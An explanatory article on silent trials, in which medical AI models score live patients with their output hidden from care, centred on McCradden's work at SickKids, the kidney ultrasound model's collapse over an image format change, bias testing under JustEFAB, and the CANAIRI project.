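# Melissa McCradden on silent trials: testing medical AI on live patient data before it affects care

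## What a silent trial is and where it falls in the path to clinical use

A silent trial tests a medical AI model on current patients, in the setting where a hospital plans to use it, while hiding the model's output from the people giving care. Researchers also call it a silent evaluation, a silent period or a shadow trial. For example, a model might estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When a nurse enters a new patient's temperature and pulse, the model produces a score within minutes, which only the research team can see. The ward's doctors and nurses treat the patient as they would without the model. Weeks later, the researchers compare each patient's score with whether they developed sepsis.

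Bioethicist Melissa McCradden and her colleagues have argued since 2020 that a silent trial belongs between building a model and letting it influence care. After a doctorate in neuroscience and a master's degree in bioethics, McCradden became the first postdoctoral fellow in AI ethics at The Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Her University of Adelaide staff profile, *APrf Melissa McCradden*, lists her as a bioethicist at SickKids from 2019 to 2024 and as its director of AI in medicine for the last two of those years. She now works in Adelaide as AI director of the Women's and Children's Health Network and a deputy director of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning. She also sits on the SickKids research ethics board, which reviews research on people.

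### Three conditions

*The silent trial* (2022), a SickKids paper by Kwong, Erdman and six colleagues, including McCradden, describes a test on patients in real time during which clinicians cannot see the predictions. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026) specifies that testing happens "in the intended clinical setting without affecting patient care". A study is therefore a silent trial only if it uses current patients, takes place in the intended setting, and keeps the output hidden from care.

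In retrospective validation, researchers test a model on past records that they held back during training, rather than on current patients. But a finished record contains information that nobody had entered when the decision had to be made. In *Do no harm* (2019), Wiens, Saria, Goldenberg and colleagues give the example of billing codes. Staff add these after the visit, so a model can use them only if they are available when it makes its prediction. Kwong and colleagues point out that live data can also arrive late or incomplete.

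Validation at another hospital can give good evidence that a model generalizes, but weaker evidence that it will work at the hospital considering it. Wiens and colleagues cite research on hospital-acquired infections in which variables associated with higher risk at one hospital were protective at another. Validation at another hospital is also a silent trial for that hospital if it plans to adopt the model and runs it on its own current patients with the output hidden.

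In a randomised trial of a model, some clinicians see its output so that researchers can compare what happens to patients with and without it. Clinicians also see the output during monitoring after launch, which makes accuracy harder to measure. If a doctor responds to a sepsis warning by giving antibiotics early, the treatment may prevent the sepsis and make the warning look like a false alarm. This problem does not arise in a silent trial because nobody acts on the score. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate models after building them, also lists external validation, silent evaluation and monitoring after deployment as separate kinds of study.

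Some studies are borderline. Suppose the research team can extract data only once a week, so the scores come up to seven days late. The University of Adelaide's page *Project CANAIRI*, about a project McCradden leads on standards for these trials, refers to "live or near-live data", so the delay alone need not disqualify the study. It is more important which data the model uses. If the team freezes each patient's data as they stood when the score would have been due, the test of accuracy is still sound. If the model instead uses the record as it looks a week later, with corrected results and late entries, the study becomes retrospective validation, however recent the patients. Even with frozen data, the study cannot show that a score would have arrived in time, which matters little for a condition that clinics follow over months but a great deal for sepsis.

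Suppose a nurse walks past a researcher's screen and glimpses a patient's score. If the nurse has no part in that patient's care, the trial is still silent, because the scores only have to be hidden from the people treating the patient. In the silent mode that Wiens and colleagues describe, a group of clinical experts looks at the predictions as they come in and reviews the errors, on the understanding that nobody acts on them. If the nurse is treating the patient, the trial is no longer silent for that patient, since the nurse may check the patient more often or call a doctor sooner because of an untested score. This extra attention can also distort the results by changing whether the patient falls ill and whether anyone records it. The reasonable course is to log the lapse and analyse the results with and without that patient. One glimpse does not invalidate a study of several hundred people,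 but if staff glimpse scores every day, the hospital is using the model on patients without having decided to.

### Reading the results

Sensitivity and specificity, two of the usual measures, depend on a threshold, the score above which the model flags a patient. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag.

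Suppose nine patients pass through the ward. Four develop sepsis, and their scores were 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The other five scored 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the model flags three of the four sepsis patients (sensitivity 75%) and does not flag four of the other five (specificity 80%). Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches the fourth sepsis patient but adds one false alarm, so sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity falls to 60%.

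A third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the four sepsis patients with each of the other five gives 20 pairs. The sepsis patient has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85.

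AUROC is useful for comparing models, but it covers every possible threshold, including ones no clinic would choose. Wiens and colleagues therefore find that reporting results at a realistic threshold is often more informative. They mention sensitivity and positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the condition (three out of four in the example, at a threshold of 0.5).

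Dataset drift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. Kwong and colleagues write that drift can occur when staff change how they define or record something, when a different mix of patients arrives (they mention COVID-19), or when the standard of care changes. Suppose the hospital in the example replaces its laboratory equipment, and the new readings push every score halfway towards 1. The patient at 0.1 now has 0.55, and the patient at 0.9 has 0.95. The order of the patients has not changed, so AUROC is still 0.85. But all nine are now above the 0.5 threshold, so sensitivity is 100%, specificity is zero and there is an alarm for everyone on the ward. A worse drift might give all nine patients the same score. Every pair would then be a tie, which counts as half, and AUROC would fall to 0.5.

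A large enough silent trial would reveal this, but retrospective validation on records from before the change would not. Size matters because in a trial with only four sepsis patients, one extra missed case lowers sensitivity by 25 percentage points.

### The SickKids pathway

McCradden learned of silent trials from Anna Goldenberg, a computer scientist at SickKids and a lead author on the 2019 paper *Do no harm*. "She was the first to publicise the importance of silent trials," McCradden told the University of Adelaide, adding that traditional research has no real equivalent. The University of Toronto's *Framework stresses responsible machine learning* presented the paper as the first published guidelines for responsible machine learning in healthcare. *Do no harm* covers silent testing in only a few lines, in a passage on deployment that recommends testing the system silently, then studying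 whether it helps patients, and then continuing to monitor it.

In September 2020, McCradden, Stephenson and Anderson (2020) proposed in a *Nature Medicine* comment, *Clinical research underlies ethical integration of healthcare artificial intelligence*, that familiar concepts from research ethics could guide AI tools into clinical practice. Elizabeth Stephenson is a cardiologist and James Anderson a bioethicist, both at SickKids. That November, the three gave a seminar on a three-phase pipeline that the hospital had recently adopted, and the announcement from the University of Toronto's Dalla Lana School of Public Health (2020) describes the phases. In January 2022, McCradden, Anderson and colleagues (2022) gave the full account in *A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning*, which addresses the role of research ethics oversight, a subject they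 considered relatively unexplored for clinical machine learning. Goldenberg was one of the seven authors. Kwong and colleagues credit the three-stage roadmap to both the 2020 comment and the 2022 framework.

Within three years, a few lines of technical advice had become a stage with its own study protocol. The table combines the 2020 announcement with the later description by Kwong and colleagues.

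| Stage | What happens | What the team has to show before going further |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory data access | Researchers get access to past records under agreed rules, build a model and test it on records they had set aside | The model tells patients with the condition from patients without it in retrospective validation |
| Silent period | The model scores current patients while its output stays hidden from care | Accuracy holds up on current patients and across groups of them; the tool fits the clinic's work; staff and patients have had their concerns heard |
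| Prospective clinical evaluation | Clinicians see the output, and researchers measure its effect on care | Patients do better on defined clinical outcomes |

None of these gates has a universal pass mark, so teams have to set one for each task. The SickKids group, for example, chose a target of 90% sensitivity for a model of kidney obstruction in infants because it judged that missed cases would be especially harmful.

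The 2020 announcement says the silent period produces feasibility and "provisional efficacy data". The efficacy data are provisional because the model's output stays hidden and changes nobody's treatment, so the trial cannot show that the model improves anyone's. Wiens and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts death in intensive care, which might reach a high AUROC by picking up the patterns of end-of-life care. Its predictions would be accurate, but the staff would learn nothing new from them. Such a model would pass a silent trial that measured only accuracy, and it would take a study of what clinicians do with the output to show that it is useless.

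That later study is hard to run. A sepsis warning system, for example, comes with new displays and routines, and randomising individual patients would force the same clinicians to switch between two ways of working. Wiens and colleagues suggest comparing outcomes before and after the launch, with a correction for the season, or running a stepped-wedge trial, in which hospital units adopt the tool one after another. Both designs take time and staff, which is a practical reason to weed out bad models first. McCradden calls the silent trial the "algorithm graveyard", an impression from her experience at one hospital, SickKids, for which she gives no failure rate. She argues that rejecting a model at this stage takes few resources, frees effort for models that work at least in a basic sense in the real clinic, and keeps hype in check.

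### How much testing devices on the market have had

Many hospitals buy their models, which may come with little public evidence from the last stage of the pathway. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, *PLOS Digital Health*, August 2026) covers every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025. The researchers searched for registered trials through links in the FDA's device summaries and for publications in PubMed, the medical literature database. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) had a registered trial, and three (0.2%) had a trial whose main outcome was one such as death, serious illness or quality of life. For 28 of the 34, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patient benefit. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices and for three of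 the trials.

Most medical AI devices reach the market through a pathway known as 510(k). The maker must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but does not have to run a new prospective trial.

Abulibdeh and colleagues counted registered trials, so they missed unregistered studies and any testing that manufacturers kept private, and they acknowledge both gaps. They did not count silent trials, which a hospital can run without registering, so the 2.5% figure doesn't show how many of these devices have been through one. But the study does show that a hospital buying an authorised device will seldom find a registered trial of it, let alone one on patients like its own. A local silent trial may then be the first check that the hospital can inspect.

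The Epic Sepsis Model is an example of what can happen without a silent trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that more than half of US hospitals had deployed it when an outside evaluation found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%) while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. A hospital can measure figures like these on its own wards before it switches the alerts on.

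Abulibdeh and colleagues also want staged evidence, but their stages differ from those at SickKids. They propose retrospective validation, then prospective studies of at least 500 patients in working clinics, then outcome trials of at least 2,000 patients. They name no silent stage between these steps. McCradden said in University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that she wants the silent trial to become a mandatory part of adopting AI tools in medicine.

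## What the SickKids kidney trial showed about performance and workflow

In August 2020 a SickKids team began a silent trial of a model that predicts from ultrasound whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 on past records to 0.50 on current patients, which is no better than guessing. The main cause of the drop was the file format of the images.

Kwong and colleagues report the trial in their 2022 paper. Lauren Erdman, a computer scientist, created the model and shares first authorship with Jethro Kwong, a urology resident. Mandy Rickard, the nurse practitioner who leads the hospital's clinic for the condition, is the last author. McCradden is the sixth of eight authors, and Kwong and colleagues list her contribution as reviewing and editing the manuscript. She had helped design the pathway that the study tested, but others did the experiment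 and the analysis.

The condition is hydronephrosis, in which one or both kidneys swell because urine drains poorly. About 70% of cases resolve without treatment, according to SickKids, but it is hard to tell early which ones will not. Clinics usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years. Some children also have a diuretic renogram, a nuclear scan that exposes them to radiation and can involve a needle and a urinary catheter. The team hoped that a prediction from the first ultrasounds would spare some children these tests and get others to surgery sooner.

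### The design and the collapse

The model takes two ultrasound views of a kidney, one lengthwise and one crosswise, and estimates the probability that it is obstructed. A kidney counted as obstructed if the child eventually had an operation to relieve the blockage. The original dataset held 1,643 kidneys from 294 patients because the team counted a kidney again each time it appeared on a new ultrasound. The model had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69% on a random fifth of this dataset.

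The first silent trial ran until December 2020 and covered 523 kidneys from 150 patients, counted the same way. Clinicians treated the children as usual without seeing the predictions. A separate research team ran the images from each visit through the model and later recorded who had surgery. The team had set the model's threshold on earlier validation data to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys.

The model flagged all 523 kidneys in the trial as obstructed, 136 correctly and 387 wrongly, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 0%. The confidence interval around the AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.50. Random scores would have given a wider interval, so the model probably gave almost every kidney the same score. The model met the 90% sensitivity target, so checking that target alone would not have revealed the problem.

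A dry run on a few dozen new images would probably have exposed this fault too, because noticing that a tool flags every child doesn't require knowing who had surgery. The five months of data were more useful for the next step, because the team could test fixes against known outcomes.

### Finding the fault

The team suspected three changes in the data. The children in the silent trial were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61 in the original data. Right kidneys made up 42% of the obstructed kidneys, up from 36%. The images also looked different, even after the team cropped and normalised both sets the same way.

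The researchers first addressed age and kidney side by giving the model both as extra inputs, but AUROC rose only to 0.51. They then set age to zero for every child and, in a separate test, set side to zero for every kidney, to see how much each input mattered. Both changes helped slightly, but the model still flagged about 385 of the 387 unobstructed kidneys.

Next, the team looked at the image files. The original images were processed JPEGs, whereas the new ones were PNGs, some processed and some not. Applying the same processing to the PNGs did not help, but when the team also saved the results as JPEGs and reloaded them, AUROC jumped to about 0.85.

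| Version of the model | Tested on | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, images only | Random fifth of past records | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original, images only | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Age set to zero | First silent trial | 0.57 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Side set to zero | First silent trial | 0.54 | 100% | 0.5% |
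| Images re-saved as JPEGs, with age and side | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Images re-saved as JPEGs, images only | First silent trial | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Retrained on both datasets, with age and side | Second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |
| Retrained on both datasets, images only | Second silent trial | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

Changing the file format raised the image-only model from 0.50 to 0.84, and adding age and side to the repaired version gained only another 0.01, so the format accounted for nearly all of the improvement. JPEG compression discards some fine detail that PNG keeps, so a network trained only on JPEGs may have learned to rely on traces of the compression, though Kwong and colleagues did not test this explanation. The random fifth that had produced the 0.90 contained the same kind of JPEGs as the training data, so testing on it could not reveal the problem.

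The 0.85 should be treated with some caution because the team had used the first trial's data to find the fault and test several repairs, keeping the one that worked. The images were also past records by then, so this step resembled retrospective validation more than a silent trial. The threshold still worked badly. With a specificity of 32%, the repaired model would have flagged about 263 of the 387 unobstructed kidneys.

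Only the second silent trial tested the repaired model on new data. The team retrained the model on the original data combined with the first trial's, then ran it on 711 kidneys from 202 patients. AUROC was 0.91 with age and kidney side as inputs and 0.92 without them, a difference well within the margin of error. The improvement over 0.85 could have come from the extra training data, a different mix of patients, or both.

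This is a good result, but a clinic would still see many false alarms. Of the 711 kidneys, 75 were obstructed. The version with age and side caught about 73 of them and wrongly flagged about 293 of the other 636, so roughly one in five flagged kidneys was obstructed. The 97% sensitivity figure is also based on few patients, since the 75 obstructed kidneys came from just 28 children.

### Workflow, families and the limits the team admits

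The team also tested whether the tool would fit into a clinic visit. Clinicians, trainees, computer scientists, web developers and patient representatives worked on the interface together. A user selects the two image files, and the program returns a probability of surgery with a heatmap of the areas that influenced it. Users without training took less than a minute on average to open the program and get a prediction. The program runs on the local computer and sends nothing over the internet.

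The tool's short running time removes one possible objection to it, but does not include the time a clinician would spend thinking about the result or explaining it to a parent. The clinical team said in meetings, before anyone had used the predictions in care, that they expected the tool to help them without lengthening visits much.

Families filled in a questionnaire after their visits. Of 44 respondents, 34 (77%) said they most wanted to know whether their child would need surgery, which the model predicts. Using AI in their care had the support of 68%. The others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it. With 44 respondents, the margin of error for support runs from about 53% to 80%, even if they were typical of the clinic's families. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had validated the questionnaire, and they took the doubts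 as a guide to what families would need explained.

They admit two further limits. Treating repeat ultrasounds of the same child as independent samples ignores what a doctor could learn from changes between visits, and it makes the dataset look larger than it is. More seriously, the model learned to predict surgery, and the decision to operate depends on the surgeon's judgement, the family's wishes and the guidelines at the time. A high score therefore means that SickKids surgeons would probably operate, not necessarily that the child needs an operation.

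Follow-up was also short for a condition that clinics monitor for years. The team submitted the paper in April 2022, at most 20 months after the first trial's earliest visits. Some kidneys counted as unobstructed may have needed surgery later.

### What hidden output leaves unknown

The second silent trial can't show whether clinicians would heed the model, ignore it or trust it too much, and any benefit to patients depends on that. Its results would be the same for a clinic where doctors ignored the model and ordered the same tests as before, so no child benefited, and for one where they trusted it completely and stopped testing whenever it gave a low score. Stopping tests on that basis would affect about 345 of the 711 kidneys, including two obstructed ones, which a later ultrasound might or might not catch.

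A silent trial can at least show how many alerts staff would have to handle. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares thresholds for one model in a hypothetical example from SickKids. A strict threshold gives about seven alerts a month, half of them correct, but catches only 19% of cases. A looser one catches 75% and gives about 49 alerts a month. A silent trial can check those counts on live data, but it can't measure whether a busy team would still be reading the alerts after six months.

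Hiding a model's output can also fail to keep it from influencing care, and the failure is hard to notice. Rickard ran the clinic and oversaw the model, and during the silent trial she found she could anticipate how it would classify an ultrasound. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* reports that the share of children she sent for invasive nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58% over three years. The research team called the effect "induced belief revision", which can come from repeatedly seeing a model's inputs and outputs, or just from collecting and labelling the data.

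SickKids attributes the fall in scans directly to her exposure to the model. That is plausible, but the evidence is one clinician's record before and after, with no comparison group, and she also gained three years of experience during that time. If the explanation is right, the accuracy figures are harder to interpret too, because the model is scored on its agreement with the clinic's decisions about surgery, and that agreement could rise because the model has influenced those decisions. The team recommends limiting clinicians' exposure to the model, especially where one person provides most of the care.

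The next study of the kidney model addresses some of this. It is planned to start in August 2026, six years after the first silent trial began, with a target of 322 children aged up to two, according to a trial record reproduced by Syfrah (2026). A clinician will first write a plan without the model: discharge, more ultrasounds, invasive testing or referral for surgery. The clinician will then see the prediction and may change the plan. The main outcome is how often the plan changes. A second clinician, who does not know whether it changed, will make the final decision.

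This design should show whether clinicians follow the model, and comparing their plans with the expert's decisions should give some idea of whether they are right to. It won't show whether children do better because of the model, since the final decision is meant to follow standard care. The model could still influence care, however, because the first clinician discusses the revised plan with the second.

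### A model that held up

A later SickKids silent trial went more smoothly. In *Development and prospective evaluation of a machine learning model to predict vomiting*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested a model for children admitted for cancer treatment or a blood stem cell transplant. At 8:30 on the morning after admission, the model estimates the child's risk of vomiting in the next 96 hours. Its AUROC was 0.730 in the retrospective phase (7,408 admissions) and 0.716 in the silent trial (340 admissions between May and August 2024).

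The kidney model scored higher than the vomiting model on retrospective data, but its performance collapsed in the silent trial while the vomiting model's barely changed. The vomiting model may have stayed steady because it used a hospital database built to supply the same curated records for training and live use. Its trial was also quick to run because each outcome was known within four days. But with 340 admissions, its score of 0.716 has a wide margin of error, from 0.649 to 0.784, and a model with that score still ranks more than a quarter of pairs incorrectly.

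The vomiting model did go into clinical use. SickKids' *AI helps predict and prevent chemotherapy-induced vomiting for kids with cancer* reports that the team now uses it to inform decisions and that the silent trial demonstrated its "safety and efficacy". The efficacy claim goes too far because nobody acted on the predictions during the trial. Yan and colleagues claim only that performance stayed satisfactory, and leave the effect on vomiting to a later study.

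That study is under way. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Vomiting Prevention in Children With Cancer* describes a trial with an expected 1,332 patients that compares the year before deployment with the year after. Each morning, pharmacists get a list of high-risk children, a care pathway and a report on each child, and take these to the medical team. If vomiting falls, it will be hard to separate the model's effect from the effects of the new care pathway, the pharmacists' extra attention, or any other change in treatment between the two years.

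Other models are following the same route. One that predicts serious cardiac events within three months entered a before-and-after trial in October 2025, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *PACT Involvement in Cardiology Patients*. The trial is testing whether more children get a consultation with PACT, the hospital's palliative care team. Several emergency department models were still in silent trials in March 2025. That month, Robert Greer, technical director of the hospital's AI initiative, said that the "vast majority" of models built there to solve a clinical problem will fail, as reported in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *SickKids gets ready to deploy their new AI apps developed in-house* (2025). He was talking about development as a whole and gave no figure for silent trials. The kidney and vomiting models both got through their silent trials, so their results don't show how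 many other models did not.

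## Testing for bias and widening the silent trial beyond accuracy

The change of image format broke the kidney model for every child. Other faults affect only some patients and may not show up in a single AUROC for the whole clinic. In 2023 McCradden, Odusi and colleagues published JustEFAB (Justice, Equity, Fairness, and Anti-Bias), a guideline for finding such faults. It covers the stages from model design through the silent trial to prospective clinical evaluation, and it draws on medical ethics and theories of justice as well as technical measures of fairness.

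McCradden, Odusi and colleagues regard a silent trial as more reliable evidence about bias than retrospective validation, in which the training and test records usually come from the same source. If that source leaves out some children or describes them less accurately, both sets of records share the flaw, and the model can still do well on the test.

The argument is strongest when the problem is which children the old dataset included. In a silent trial, the model can score every eligible child who comes to the clinic, including the kinds of children the dataset missed. The team can also plan to record information that old records may lack, such as the language a family speaks at home.

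### When a gap in performance is unfair

JustEFAB uses the term "ethically significant bias" only for a performance gap that would lead to treating patients systematically differently because of their identity rather than their clinical need. Suppose a model predicts which children arriving with an asthma attack will need a hospital bed, and it flags 30% of those from a poor district and 15% from a rich one. If the children from the poor district breathe dirtier air and arrive sicker, the difference reflects clinical need, and forcing the two rates to match would send sick children home.

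Now suppose that among the children who do need a bed, the model flags 90% of those from the rich district and 70% of those from the poor one. If doctors act on the score, equally sick children would get different care. If a specialist examined every child with an attack whatever the model predicted, the same gap might not change anyone's treatment. So to judge whether a model is fair, the team needs to know how the clinic will use its output as well as how accurate it is.

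### The kidney model's subgroups

Kwong and colleagues checked whether their retrained model performed differently by sex, side of the swelling, ultrasound machine and postal code, using the 711 kidneys of the second silent trial. Sensitivity was at least 95% in every group that contained an obstructed kidney. Specificity varied much more. In their own results, it was 48% for children with swelling only on the left and 50% for two of the postal areas, yet they write that it was above 50% in all cases and that every group would therefore benefit.

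The table adds the number of obstructed kidneys each sensitivity figure is based on. The last column is the lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval, calculated as if every scan were an independent case.

| Group | Obstructed kidneys | Sensitivity | Specificity | True sensitivity could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 69 | 97% | 53% | 90% |
| Girls | 6 | 100% | 59% | 54% |
| Swelling on the left only | 61 | 97% | 48% | 89% |
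| Swelling on the right only | 13 | 100% | 60% | 75% |
| Swelling on both sides | 1 | 100% | 58% | 3% |
| Philips machine | 23 | 96% | 53% | 78% |
| Samsung machine | 17 | 100% | 58% | 80% |
| Toshiba machine | 32 | 97% | 53% | 84% |

The model caught all six obstructed kidneys in girls. A model that catches only 54% of such kidneys would catch six out of six about once in 40 tries, so this result is weak evidence that the tested model works as well for girls as for boys. Larger groups have the same problem to a lesser degree. Catching nine kidneys out of ten is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Repeat scans of the same child widen the uncertainty further.

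Kwong and colleagues report an interval of 100% to 100% for girls, which looks certain but rests on only six cases, all of which the model caught. Methods that estimate uncertainty by resampling the observed cases always give this interval when a group has no misses, because there are no misses to draw. A hospital reading a bias table should first check the number of cases, which Kwong and colleagues give in a separate table of patient characteristics.

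The model missed two obstructed kidneys. Both were left kidneys in boys, and the two scans could be of the same child, which is too little evidence to support a claim of bias.

The false alarms involve far more kidneys. The model wrongly flagged 52% of unobstructed kidneys when the swelling was only on the left and 40% when it was only on the right. This gap may be partly chance, and it isn't ethically significant bias as JustEFAB defines it, because the side of a kidney is not an identity. The gap would still matter to the families if a flag led to a nuclear scan.

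Sex is harder to judge. Specificity was slightly better for girls, so an unobstructed girl was slightly less likely than an unobstructed boy to get a false alarm. But obstruction was about half as common in girls (6 of 112 kidneys, against 69 of 599). As a result, roughly 12% of the flagged kidneys in girls were obstructed, compared with 21% in boys. A clinician who treated every flag alike would refer girls on weaker evidence. When a condition is rarer in one group, a model with equal sensitivity and specificity in both groups will have a higher share of false alarms among its flags in that group. A team has to choose which of these figures should be equal, and the choice depends on whether a missed case or a needless test does more harm.

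The postal codes are a crude guide to social disadvantage. Kwong and colleagues grouped them by first letter, and M covers all of Toronto, so the analysis would miss a gap in the model's performance between the city's rich and poor districts. One area had no obstructed kidneys, so the model's sensitivity there is unknown. The analysis did not cover ethnicity, income or language.

### When the new labels carry the old bias

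JustEFAB's argument also has a limit that more patients would not remove, because the outcomes in a silent trial may reflect unequal care. The kidney trial's labels, for example, record who had surgery. If surgeons operated later or less often on one group of children than on others with the same degree of blockage, the current labels would repeat the pattern in the old ones.

Suppose 100 children from the poor district need a bed, but doctors admit only 60. The asthma model has learned from earlier decisions of the same kind, so it flags 54 of the 60 and none of the 40 whom the doctors send home. In both retrospective validation and the silent trial, its sensitivity is 90% when measured against admissions but 54% when measured against need.

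A better outcome measure can expose the difference. The team could count children who came back within two days, or ask experts to review the cases without seeing the model's output or the original decision. In the trial of IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, three expert readers also graded each image without seeing the system's answer, and the majority grade was used. Expert readers can share a prejudice too, but their grades do not depend on who got treatment.

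So the silent trial is better evidence than retrospective validation when the patients or the data have changed, but it may be no better when the bias lies in the clinical decision used as the label. McCradden and three co-authors argued in 2023 that researchers need patient outcomes, measured after the silent trial, to confirm whether a "fair" algorithm leads to fair treatment.

### From the model to the practices around it

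*A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) makes that argument using a concept from drug research, the intervention ensemble. A drug helps only at the right dose, on the right schedule and for the right patients, so a drug trial tests the drug together with those instructions. Likewise, an AI evaluation should test the model together with the knowledge and procedures that make it useful.

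McCradden and colleagues list six things to specify:

- the use case, meaning how the tool should bring a benefit
- the task it performs and how its output enters clinical decisions
- the performance that would count as success, compared with the alternatives
- its performance across groups of patients
- the conditions under which it works, and those under which it probably won't
- a plan for monitoring it after launch

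They apply the list to IDx-DR. In a trial at ten primary care sites, it had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%. The patients were adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease, and operators with four hours of training used a standard camera. About 24% of the patients had the disease, and 73% of positive results were correct. In a clinic where only 5% had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only about 31% of positive results correct, so the clinic would need a different plan for handling them. When McCradden and colleagues wrote, nobody had directly tested whether the system improved patients' outcomes, and they could find no published account of continuing safety checks.

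Two of their other examples show what a test of the model alone can miss. The benefit of Sepsis Watch, a warning system for sepsis, relied heavily on nurses who urged treating teams to respond to its warnings. And a model for detecting respiratory conditions on X-rays did considerably better on patients who already had a chest tube, a treatment for such conditions, and so needed the model least. A team running a silent trial would find this problem if it separated the results for treated and untreated patients. The reliance on nurses is harder to find, because the model's output is hidden and nurses have no warnings to pass on.

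McCradden and colleagues base their case for the wider approach partly on a systematic review in which two-fifths of the AI tools that had reached clinical trials failed to beat standard care. They hope that specifying the whole ensemble beforehand will raise the success rate, but acknowledge that they had not evaluated its effect. Some of those tools may have failed because the prediction gave doctors nothing they could use, in which case a fuller description would not have helped.

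### CANAIRI and the translational trial

All four researchers behind the 2023 framework also co-wrote the January 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper that introduced CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials. *CANAIRI* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) applies the concern with surrounding practices to the silent trial itself. Its co-authors include Erdman, Goldenberg and Rickard, who worked on the kidney model. The abstract, which Google Research lists under the title *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, describes silent trials as under-used, both in how many hospitals run them and in what they examine. It mentions local fairness checks and patient engagement as neglected uses.

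CANAIRI calls the wider version a translational trial. According to the University of Adelaide, it adds human factors, implementation science, systems integration, social licence (whether the community accepts the tool), law and ethics, economics, environmental effects and regulation. For the sepsis model described earlier, a team might ask whether an alert would reach a nurse with time to act on it, who would be liable for a missed case, and what the extra blood tests would cost. The team can study these questions while the model's output stays hidden. For instance, staff can try the display on last month's patients, and an economist can estimate costs from the number of alerts the model would have raised.

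Widening the trial makes its results harder to judge. A team can check a model's sensitivity against a target, but there is no agreed pass mark for social licence or environmental effects. A team keen to launch could excuse mediocre accuracy because families are enthusiastic and the interface is smooth. Teams could guard against this by first setting a minimum accuracy for each important group, then treating the other areas as additional requirements.

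The University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* describes the project's three tasks: to establish current practice from the literature and interviews, to survey experts and turn their views into practical guidance, and to produce materials for patients, clinicians, developers and decision-makers. By February 2025 the steering group had 30 members. The wider team included young people, caregivers and Aboriginal community representatives, and was forming a partnership with the Aboriginal Health Unit at the Women's and Children's Hospital in Adelaide. McCradden said the project focused on the silent stage because there was a "total lack of guidance" on how to do it. That slightly overstates the gap, since she had co-written the 2022 kidney paper, which offers questions on dataset drift, bias, feasibility and attitudes. However, that list came from one hospital and is not a standard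 that others have agreed on.

In the literature review, published in February 2026, researchers found huge variation in how teams run silent trials and what they measure, the University of Adelaide reports. Lana Tikhomirov, the corresponding author and a doctoral student whom McCradden helps supervise, said that some trials focused on metrics with no clinical use, while others did the bare minimum and gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. There were still no formal guidelines, and CANAIRI, which was developing some, had apparently not published them by early December 2026.

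CANAIRI's members have an interest in finding that silent trials need guidance, so outside evidence is valuable. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, published in July 2026 by a team in Saudi Arabia that shares no authors with the CANAIRI paper, covers 18 studies of models after development. In several, overall accuracy did not reveal a problem. One study found clinically meaningful changes in imaging data with no obvious fall in overall performance. In another, a hip fracture model separated patients well overall but had an unstable threshold and failed on abnormal bones. A third, of radiology models already in use, recorded failures in the routing of images as well as in the models themselves.

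This supports looking beyond a single accuracy figure. It supports the full translational trial less clearly, because none of the 18 studies was a prospective interventional trial, and none compared hospitals that ran a wide silent trial with hospitals that ran a narrow one. The review is also only partly independent, because its main example of a model deteriorating in a silent trial is the SickKids kidney study, and a CANAIRI member led the hip fracture study.

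### What a small hospital could manage

McCradden would like silent trials to become mandatory, but some hospitals may not be able to run them. Kwong and colleagues advise that a hospital needs enough patients, AI expertise, close ties between clinicians and researchers, somewhere to store the data and the model, and a clinical champion who can secure funding. SickKids has all of these, while a 25-bed rural hospital may have none.

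Extra money would not solve the shortage of patients. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within six percentage points takes roughly 100 patients with the condition. A small hospital that sees 1,000 eligible patients a year, 5% of whom have the condition, would need two years to estimate overall sensitivity that precisely. For a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, with the condition equally common, it would need 20 years, and the model would be long out of date by then. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a review of published work, finds that low data volume and quality make evaluations of predictive models less robust in rural areas.

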